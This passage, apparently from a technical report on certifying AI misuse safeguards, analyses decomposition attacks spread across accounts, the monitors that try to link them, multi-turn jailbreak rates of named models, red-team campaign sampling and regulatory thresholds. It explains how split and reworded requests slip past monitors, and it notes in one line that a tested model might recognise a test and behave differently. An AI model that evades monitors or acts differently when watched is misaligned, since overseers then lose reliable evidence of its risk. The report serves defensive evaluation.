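The researchers replayed the balanced version under 65,000 settings, and the results matched the formula. This checks the mathematics, but the percentages depend on how many benign requests the researchers wrote for each operation, and real demand may be quite different.

The 24.93 percent is a share of the benign requests for these particular operations. If 1 in 1,000 of the example service's sessions made such a request, blocking 24.93 percent of them would affect about 249 sessions in a million. Sun and colleagues warn that measuring refusals against all sessions in this way can make a burdensome policy look minor. Still, an operator worried about a catastrophic task might reasonably accept 249 refusals a month. The refusals would always fall on the same people, those whose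 work requires the blocked piece.

### Benign users in stable groups

The trade-off is much better for the service if it can recognise benign users. Suppose all 24 benign requests for C come from one engineering firm's account, while the attacker uses a new account. The service can block the first request for C from any account it hasn't seen before and allow the rest. This stops the attacker and blocks only one of the firm's 24 requests.

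When Sun and colleagues arranged their 11,393 benign requests in stable groups like this, the service could stop every task by blocking about 0.80 percent of them, or one request for each of the 91 tasks. When the same requests were arranged so that every benign user's work arrived through a new group, it had to block the full 17.54 percent. Both figures still assume one attempt per operation.

Real services presumably lie in between. The researchers tried 800 random groupings with a 1 percent limit on blocked benign requests. The attacker's median success rate was 80 percent, and the rates for the middle nine-tenths of the groupings ranged from 36 to 91 percent. The researchers had no data on which groupings resemble a real service, because public chat collections don't reliably show which accounts belong together. An operator could at least check how many of the requests for a given piece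 of a task come from accounts with a long history.

Stable groups also help with counting. In the example of the 25 requests for C, they would let an auditor exclude the 22 from trusted customers, provided those customers do not share their answers.

### Grouping requests by purpose

When accounts don't show which requests belong together, a monitor can try to group requests by purpose. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that clusters similar conversations from different accounts and passes suspicious clusters to a language model. With 100 benign conversations for every attack conversation, it caught 65.8 percent of attack campaigns, compared with 55 percent for a monitor that read one conversation at a time. Both wrongly refused a request in 1.47 percent of benign conversations. The difference in detection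 was larger with less benign traffic. At a wrongful refusal rate of 1.47 percent, a service with a million harmless sessions would wrongly refuse requests in about 14,700 of them.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose first author also led the August analysis, describes a detection system that uses no account data. The system detected more than 76 percent of harmful tasks in the researchers' own data, with a false-positive rate below 0.2 percent.

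These results are compatible with the proof. In both datasets, the pieces of an attack tended to share a recognisable purpose, and the benign traffic was mostly other kinds of work. Similarity between requests was therefore good evidence that their answers would be used together. The August analysis removed that evidence by adding benign requests for the same pieces. The monitors were allowed to block at most 1 percent of those requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. At the settings chosen under these limits, TwinGate and a clustering monitor modelled on the one by Brown and colleagues blocked nothing on the main test set. The best of the eight practical monitors that stayed within the limits on that set let 97.64 percent of attacks succeed.

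That comparison is somewhat unfair to the original systems. The clustering monitor used a small language model as its judge, and TwinGate read less than 5 percent of a typical request, though fixing this didn't produce a usable setting. More importantly, the researchers assigned the attacker's role evenly among matching requests, so a monitor couldn't tell attackers from benign users by their wording. The test measures what happens if both groups ask for the same things in the same way, but not how often they do.

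In the paper that defined composed risk, Liao and colleagues also studied the grouping step by itself. They trained a small text model to find requests that serve the same hidden goal even when they look unrelated. Their test set had 334 tasks, half of them harmful, split into 2,005 requests. For each request, the model searched for the others from the same task. After another model had reworded the requests, the small model's top ten results included an average of 64.9 percent of the matching requests, compared with 58.8 percent for the best of the larger models.

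They then hid the requests among 50,000 real user queries from WildChat and recorded how often the top result came from the right task:

| Requests added to the 50,000 queries | Top result from the right task |
| --- | --- |
| None beyond the task's own | 95.7% |
| All requests from 24 other tasks | 91.0% |
| Five look-alikes from other tasks for each search | 77.2% |

Look-alikes reduced accuracy far more than the volume of traffic did. The researchers picked the look-alikes with their own model, which probably made the last row harder for that model than for its competitors. With both kinds of distractor added, the five models found a correct top result for 88.0 to 95.7 percent of benign requests but only 51.3 to 62.2 percent of harmful ones. The links are therefore less reliable for harmful requests, which are the ones an auditor most needs to link.

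This test counts a result as correct if it is another request from the same task. Requests from two strangers working towards the same goal would also look like a match, so even a perfect score would not show who received the answers.

### How linking errors bias the count

Return to the 100 campaigns on the example service, of which about 74 succeed. An auditor who links requests imperfectly can miss a link, so that one campaign looks like two unfinished ones, or create a false link, so that several strangers look like one successful attacker. Suppose the auditor splits half of the campaigns in two, or wrongly assembles 50 complete sets from unrelated customers, or does both:

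| Linking errors | Apparent campaigns | Apparently completed | Apparent success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 74 | 74% |
| Half of the campaigns split | 150 | 37 | 25% |
| 50 false sets | 150 | 124 | 83% |
| Both | 200 | 87 | 44% |

Missed links lower the count of completed tasks and raise the count of campaigns, and both changes reduce the success rate. In the last row, the count of 87 is fairly close to the true 74, but only because the two errors happen to offset each other. The success rate is still far too low.

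The direction of the bias also depends on how common attacks are. Liao and colleagues gave each reworded request and its five closest matches to Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, and asked whether the underlying task was harmful. It flagged 843 of 1,102 requests from harmful tasks and 81 of 903 from benign ones. In total it flagged 46 percent of requests, an underestimate of the 55 percent that came from harmful tasks. On the example service, 600 of a million requests belong to campaigns, so the same error rates would produce about 459 correct flags and 89,600 false ones. That total is about 150 times the number of campaign requests.

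Subtracting the expected number of false flags would not make the estimate reliable, because the false-positive rate has a standard error of at least 0.95 percentage points and the campaigns make up only 0.06 percent of the traffic. Qwen3-14B, a judge that flags fewer requests, wrongly flagged 32 benign requests but missed 457 harmful ones. At those rates, it would still produce about 35,400 false flags on the example service.

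An auditor can estimate what fraction of links are missed by planting campaigns whose links are known. Measuring false links requires a set of real customers who are known not to share their answers.

### Evidence from outside the log

Identity checks would show which accounts belong to the same person. Suppose they show that, across the 95 accounts, ten people each received an A, a B and a C. Then at least 10 tasks were completed, but the number could still be as high as 25, because the others may be passing their answers to one another. Identity checks raise the lower end of the range, but to lower the upper end, the auditor also needs some reason to think that people don't pool what they receive.

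An operator can provide that reason by controlling how people use the answers. If customers could run the code for A, B and C only inside the operator's own sandbox (a closed computing environment), the operator could record which pieces were combined in one program. If there were ten such programs and customers could not take the pieces elsewhere, the count would be exactly 10. This is more practical for agents than for chat, because anyone can copy a written answer. It also makes the service less useful to honest customers, who often want to take their code with them.

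Sun and colleagues list other options, including reputation, payment, rate limits and restricted tools. Charging for each new account makes a campaign spread over many accounts more expensive, though it doesn't show who owns them. All of these measures also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Requiring payment excludes some people who cannot pay, and checking identity excludes those who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. Privacy-preserving credentials, which they also list, could in principle limit each person to one account without revealing a name, although people could still share their answers.

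Searching for links between sessions reduces users' privacy even without identity checks. Liao and colleagues note that their method would require a company to keep and search sensitive conversations across sessions, which raises questions about consent, retention and access. A search could also combine an innocent user's unrelated requests into something that looks like a harmful plan. OpenAI gave up the ability to link sessions by account to protect privacy when it removed account identifiers from its simulated deployments.

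Even an operator that accepted all these drawbacks would see only its own customers' requests. If an attacker gets A from one company and B and C from another, neither company's log contains the whole task. To find the link, the companies would have to compare records about their users, and the loss of privacy would then extend to both companies' customers.

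## Certificates for whole conversations and attack campaigns

An auditor who runs test attacks knows which answers belong together, so the linking problem does not arise. The auditor can then treat a whole conversation or campaign as one trial and score it once, at the end. If test campaigns succeed 73.5 percent of the time, like those on the example service, two of them would have a 93 percent chance of completing at least one harmful task.

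### Conversations as trials

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) treats each conversation as one trial. Its method, C3LLM, gives an interval for the probability that a randomly generated conversation draws out dangerous information. The paper was presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference.

They took 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, 28 of them chemical or biological and 40 in cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote related but milder questions, and the researchers kept 100. They connected two questions in a graph if a text model rated them as similar but not nearly identical. A random process then picks five different questions in order, which makes one conversation. There are about 9 billion possible sequences for each goal, and the process has four versions:

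- It picks questions at random and adds a jailbreak prompt to about one in five.
- It moves only between connected questions.
- It does the same but ends on a question close to the harmful goal.
- It chooses each question partly by whether the model refused the last one.

For each goal and version, the researchers ran 50 conversations and had GPT-4o judge the responses. A conversation counted as harmful if at least one response revealed the information specified in the goal. They calculated a two-sided 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval. The interval is valid even for the fourth version, in which each question depends on the previous reply, because the 50 conversations each start afresh and are therefore independent.

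The table gives the median interval across goals, for whichever version produced the highest one:

| Model | Chemical and biological goals | Cybercrime goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nova Premier | 1.3–16.5% | 0.1–10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1–33.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2–48.8% | 43.2–71.8% |
| Mistral Large | 55.4–82.1% | 65.2–89.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1% | 72.1–93.5% |

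DeepSeek-R1's interval for cybercrime corresponds to 42 or 43 harmful conversations out of 50. Wang and colleagues call Nova Premier and Claude Sonnet 4 the safest of the six models, although Claude gave dangerous information in about a third of the conversations for a typical cybercrime goal. All six models date from 2024 or 2025. The intervals don't account for errors in GPT-4o's labels.

The medians describe a typical goal and are not confidence intervals for the whole set. A model could have a low median and still fail badly on a few goals.

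Wang and colleagues also compared their lower limits with simpler baselines. For DeepSeek-R1 and cybercrime, the lower limit was more than 5 percentage points above the harm rate for single questions in 157 of 160 combinations of goal and version. Much of that gap could come from counting whole conversations rather than single questions. If each question independently had a 10 percent chance of a harmful answer, a conversation of five questions would have a 41 percent chance of at least one. Compared with fixed five-question conversations, which are a fairer baseline, the lower limit was more than 5 percentage points higher in only 22 of the 160 combinations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the baselines are not directly comparable.

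### What 50 clean conversations leave open

If none of the 50 conversations is harmful, the 95 percent upper bound on the harm rate is 5.8 percent for a one-sided interval and 7.1 percent for a two-sided one. Nova Premier produced no harmful conversations on more than half of the cybercrime goals under two of the four versions, but for each of those goals the data cannot rule out a harm rate of about 1 in 17. Certifying a rate below 1 in 10,000 for every goal and version would take 272 samples of 29,956 conversations each, with no harmful conversations in any of them, or about 8.1 million conversations in total.

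An auditor could pool the goals to get a tighter bound, but it would apply only to the average rate across goals. If all 40 cybercrime goals had clean records, the 2,000 conversations would bound that average at 0.15 percent. The rate for any one goal could still be as high as 5.8 percent, which matters because an attacker needs only one goal.

Wang and colleagues chose 50 conversations because the intervals had roughly stabilised by then in their tests, though they keep shrinking with larger samples. With 17 harmful conversations in 50, the interval runs from 21 to 49 percent, and with 68 in 200 it would run from about 27 to 41 percent.

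Another reason the method is better at proving risk than at excluding it is that only its lower limits apply to a capable attacker. An attacker can run the same random process, so the best available attack succeeds at least as often as the process does, which is at least 72.1 percent of the time for DeepSeek-R1. An attacker may also find a better sequence of questions and exceed the upper limits. Longer conversations, for example, generally raised the intervals for Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude.

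C3LLM also misses harm that no single response contains. GPT-4o judged each response against the goal separately, so a conversation with five answers that were dangerous only in combination would count as harmless. An auditor could fix that by having the judge read the whole conversation, but the judge would still miss harm from answers that an attacker collects in separate conversations and combines elsewhere.

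### From red-team effort to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) counts answers combined across conversations. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, a hypothetical developer pays a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The testers may split a request into parts and assemble the result from any number of conversations. A grader scores the assembled information from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as what the same model would provide without safeguards.

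The developer records how long each tester takes to get one answer, two answers, and so on. Banning testers' accounts would interrupt this work, so the developer only tells them when they would have lost an account and adds time to their totals. A second team determines how much time to add by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks.

The developer then converts the delay into expected harm. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the average damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time that people put in, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The expected harm per year is

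a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates this with and without the AI assistant, and the difference, called the uplift, must stay below a threshold. (As printed, the formula for the case without an assistant uses the success probabilities for the unguarded model, evidently by mistake.)

For the guarded model, the developer shifts the success curve. If an attacker needs r answers to reach a given chance of success, the safeguards leave that chance unchanged but add the time it takes to get r answers past them. For example, suppose that 200 people a year each spend 20 days on an attempt:

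- With an unguarded model, they get five useful answers a day, and 10 percent succeed. That makes 20 successes a year.
- The safeguards cost them an extra 0.3 days per answer. In 20 days they get only 40 answers, as many as the unguarded model would give in 8 days. If 2 percent succeed with that much help, there are 4 successes.
- With no assistant at all, 1 percent succeed, which makes 2 successes.

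The guarded assistant therefore adds 2 successes a year. At $5 million of damage each, the uplift is $10 million a year.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, which is harder for some than for others:

- **Success takes at least two weeks.** A split task that needs six answers might take an afternoon, and the model would leave it out. Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause great harm.
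- **The number of attempts is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.** If a more capable assistant doubles the number of people who try, the estimate of harm is half what it should be.
- **Attempts are independent.** The expected harm doesn't depend on this, because expected values add up however the attempts are related. The chance of a terrible year does. With 200 attempts and a 2 percent chance each, the average is 4 successes, but if the attempts all succeed or all fail together, there is a 2 percent chance of 200.
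- **The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.** It might also increase the damage from each success.
- **Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.** Real attackers may switch to a route that the safeguards cover less well. Letting the testers reword and split requests helps, but the set of harmful requests is still the one that the developer's experts wrote.
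- **Attackers want a fixed number of answers per day.** An automated attack may benefit from thousands. Clymer and colleagues advise choosing a high number to be cautious, but in their formula a higher number means more answers to extract for the same progress, which lowers the estimated risk. In the example above, going from five answers a day to ten would reduce the attacker's 20 days of work from 8 days' worth of unguarded help to 5.

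Safeguards can also fail after release, so the developer keeps testing and promises to correct the deployment within a month of seeing the risk approach the threshold. In one simulation, a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard suddenly appears, and the risk crosses the threshold three months later. That delay comes from the parameters chosen for the example and the assumption that attempts are slow.

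Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Experts estimate most of its inputs, and the result has no stated error probability, so it is not yet a certificate.

### A sampling plan for campaigns

Acceptance sampling can supply an error probability for one of those inputs, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Each trial is one campaign in which a tester gets a harmful task, a budget and a time limit, uses as many sessions and accounts as a real attacker could, and submits a result at the end. A trial counts as a harm event if the tester completes the task.

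If the true success rate is 5 percent, the chance that 59 independent campaigns all fail is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent. An auditor who sees all 59 fail can therefore certify a success rate below 5 percent with at most a 5 percent chance of false certification. If real attackers make at most 200 attempts a year and do no better than the testers, the expected number of successes is at most 10 a year. The actual number could be higher by chance. With a success rate of exactly 5 percent and 200 independent attempts a year, more than 15 attempts would succeed in about 4 percent of years.

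Lower limits quickly become expensive. The last column assumes that each campaign takes one person two weeks, the shortest attempt in the safety case:

| Expected successes allowed per year | Success rate to rule out | Failed campaigns needed | Person-years of testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5% | 59 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1% | 299 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 598 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 0.05% | 5,990 | 230 |

Automated attackers could run campaigns much faster, but the auditor would need evidence that they are as good as the people they replace.

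A plan of 59 campaigns also rejects many good systems. A system with a true attack success rate of 1 percent would fail 45 percent of the time. Allowing one successful campaign raises the requirement to 93 campaigns and lowers the chance of failing to 24 percent. If the developer fixes a weakness revealed by a successful campaign, the auditor has to start the count again because the system has changed.

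The certificate also depends on who does the testing. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more skilled than the average novice attacker, have at least the same resources, earn large sums for success and own no shares in the developer. The novice they have in mind has less than $30,000 and little relevant experience. A bound from such a test would be little evidence about attacks by a state-sponsored group like the one in Anthropic's espionage report.

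### Probes, testers and positive controls

The probes in a campaign are not independent trials, because each depends on the replies before it. If one expert sends 5,900 probes in a single campaign and never succeeds, counting each probe as a trial would give an upper bound of about 1 in 2,000 on the success rate. But the campaign is only one trial, so the upper bound on the success rate of campaigns is 95 percent. Kaur defines an independent repetition as rerunning the whole procedure from the start, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over.

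Campaigns by the same tester may resemble one another, like sessions from one account. If the intraclass correlation between a tester's campaigns is at most 0.2, the bound used earlier for accounts shows that 21 testers running six campaigns each are enough, for a total of 126 campaigns instead of 59. An auditor who knows nothing about the correlation needs 59 different testers.

Even then, 59 failures may only mean that the testers were not good enough. The auditor can check with a positive control, a test on a model where the attack ought to succeed. Two such controls seem necessary. Testing a model with its safeguards removed shows whether the testers can complete the tasks at all, and testing a model with a known weakness in its safeguards shows whether they can find a weakness. DecompBench shows why the first control is needed. A small model without refusals completed none of the undivided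 tasks, so its failures were not evidence about safeguards.

The control's result can help adjust the bound. If testers succeed only half as often as real attackers would, the upper bound from 59 failed campaigns is about 10 percent for the attackers' success rate, instead of 5, and 20 a year for the expected number of successes. The control cannot measure this ratio directly because it tests the testers on a different system and includes no real attackers.

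Kaur's likelihood ratio also depends on how often the procedure succeeds against acceptable models, so a high success rate in the control is not enough. With Kaur's earlier figures of 90 percent for unsafe models and 10 percent for acceptable ones, each failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 9. If the figure for acceptable models were 85 percent, five failures would divide the odds by only about 7.6. The control also overstates how well the procedure works if the tested model recognises the test and behaves differently.

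### Planted campaigns and the number of real attempts

The figure of 200 attempts a year was an assumption, and the true number cannot be determined from the service's log. In principle, an operator could estimate it by planting test campaigns in live traffic without telling the people who run the monitor. If the monitor catches a fraction d of the planted campaigns, and reviewers confirm k real ones among its other catches, the estimated number of real attempts is k/d. This method is an inference from sampling arithmetic, and it works like estimating the number of fish in a lake by releasing marked fish and counting how many are caught again.

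Suppose the operator plants 100 campaigns over a year and the monitor detects 40. It also detects 40 real ones. The estimate is 40/0.4, or 100 real attempts. To turn this into an upper bound, the auditor has to allow for errors in three places, and can divide the 5 percent chance of false certification between them:

- **Detection rate, 1.25 percent.** With 40 detections out of 100, the lower bound on d is about 29 percent.
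- **Number detected, 1.25 percent.** At that detection rate, 40 or fewer detections would be this unlikely if there were more than about 186 real attempts.
- **Success rate, 2.5 percent.** Ruling out a success rate of 5 percent at this stricter level takes 72 failed campaigns instead of 59.

The three shares add up to 5 percent, so the auditor can state with 95 percent confidence that the expected number of successes is at most 186 × 0.05, or 9.3 a year. If campaigns are expensive, the auditor could split the 5 percent unevenly, giving 4 percent to the success rate and 1 percent to the number of attempts. This reduces the number of campaigns needed to 63 but loosens the limit on attempts.

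The estimate is valid only if the monitor detects planted and real campaigns equally often. If it catches 40 percent of planted campaigns but 10 percent of real ones, 40 detections mean about 400 real campaigns, but the operator would estimate 100. Real attackers have more reason to hide than testers do, so the estimate is probably too low. The operator could plant campaigns that are as hard to detect as real ones, but would have to know what share of real attackers use each method. If half of them use accounts that the service cannot link, and the monitor never detects those, the true number is twice the estimate. Planting more campaigns would not reveal the missing half, because those attacks produce no detections.

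Reviewers must also confirm that the detections in real traffic are attacks. Wrongly linking unrelated users would inflate the count, which makes the certificate more conservative but could cause a good service to fail.

### Who should set the threshold

Clymer and colleagues have the developer set the threshold by translating the risk levels in its own safety policy into a number. If a public authority chose the threshold instead, as Levy and Perl propose, the number and the reasons for it would go into the certification record, where regulators could audit and affected people could contest them. Levy and Perl compare such a threshold to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society tolerates for the sake of mobility.

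A public threshold suits attack campaigns because the victims are often not the developer's customers and have no say in its safety policy. The developer also profits from releasing the model, so it has a reason to choose a lenient threshold.

The authority has to know what a test can establish. In their example of a car's emergency brake, Levy and Perl borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. They say the developer can calculate the sample size in advance with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error. At 99 percent confidence, this requires about 2.3 billion billion samples, even if the estimated failure rate is zero. An exact plan that allows no failures would require about 4.6 billion. Testing attack campaigns becomes impractical at a much looser limit. An authority that accepted one success in ten years, with 200 attempts a year, would need 230 person-years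 of failed attacks. For cases like this, under Kaur's reporting template, the developer states that clean results cannot certify the category and names the other evidence it relies on.

Levy and Perl found no numerical limit in the main legal frameworks they examined, but some documents set one for a narrower quantity. xAI (2025) issued a risk management framework in August 2025. Its condition for deployment, as quoted in a critical blog post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, was "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". According to the post, xAI did not specify whether this includes jailbreaks, which leaves the population undefined. The post also notes that xAI did not report whether it had met the condition. In the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026, the section on accepting risk refers to risk tiers, safety margins and an overall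 judgement, but gives no rate.

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In one of the standard's tests, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of 300 questions that it should refuse, according to a summary by Tech Jack Solutions, a vendor. CSET says in its notes that it is unclear how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are.

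If the vendor's summary is right, this is an acceptance sampling plan with n = 300 and c = 15. A model that answers exactly 5 percent of such questions would pass about 57 percent of the time. To keep that chance below 5 percent, the plan could allow at most 8 answers. The Chinese test and xAI's 2025 condition both count answers to single questions, so a model could meet either one and still help complete every split task.
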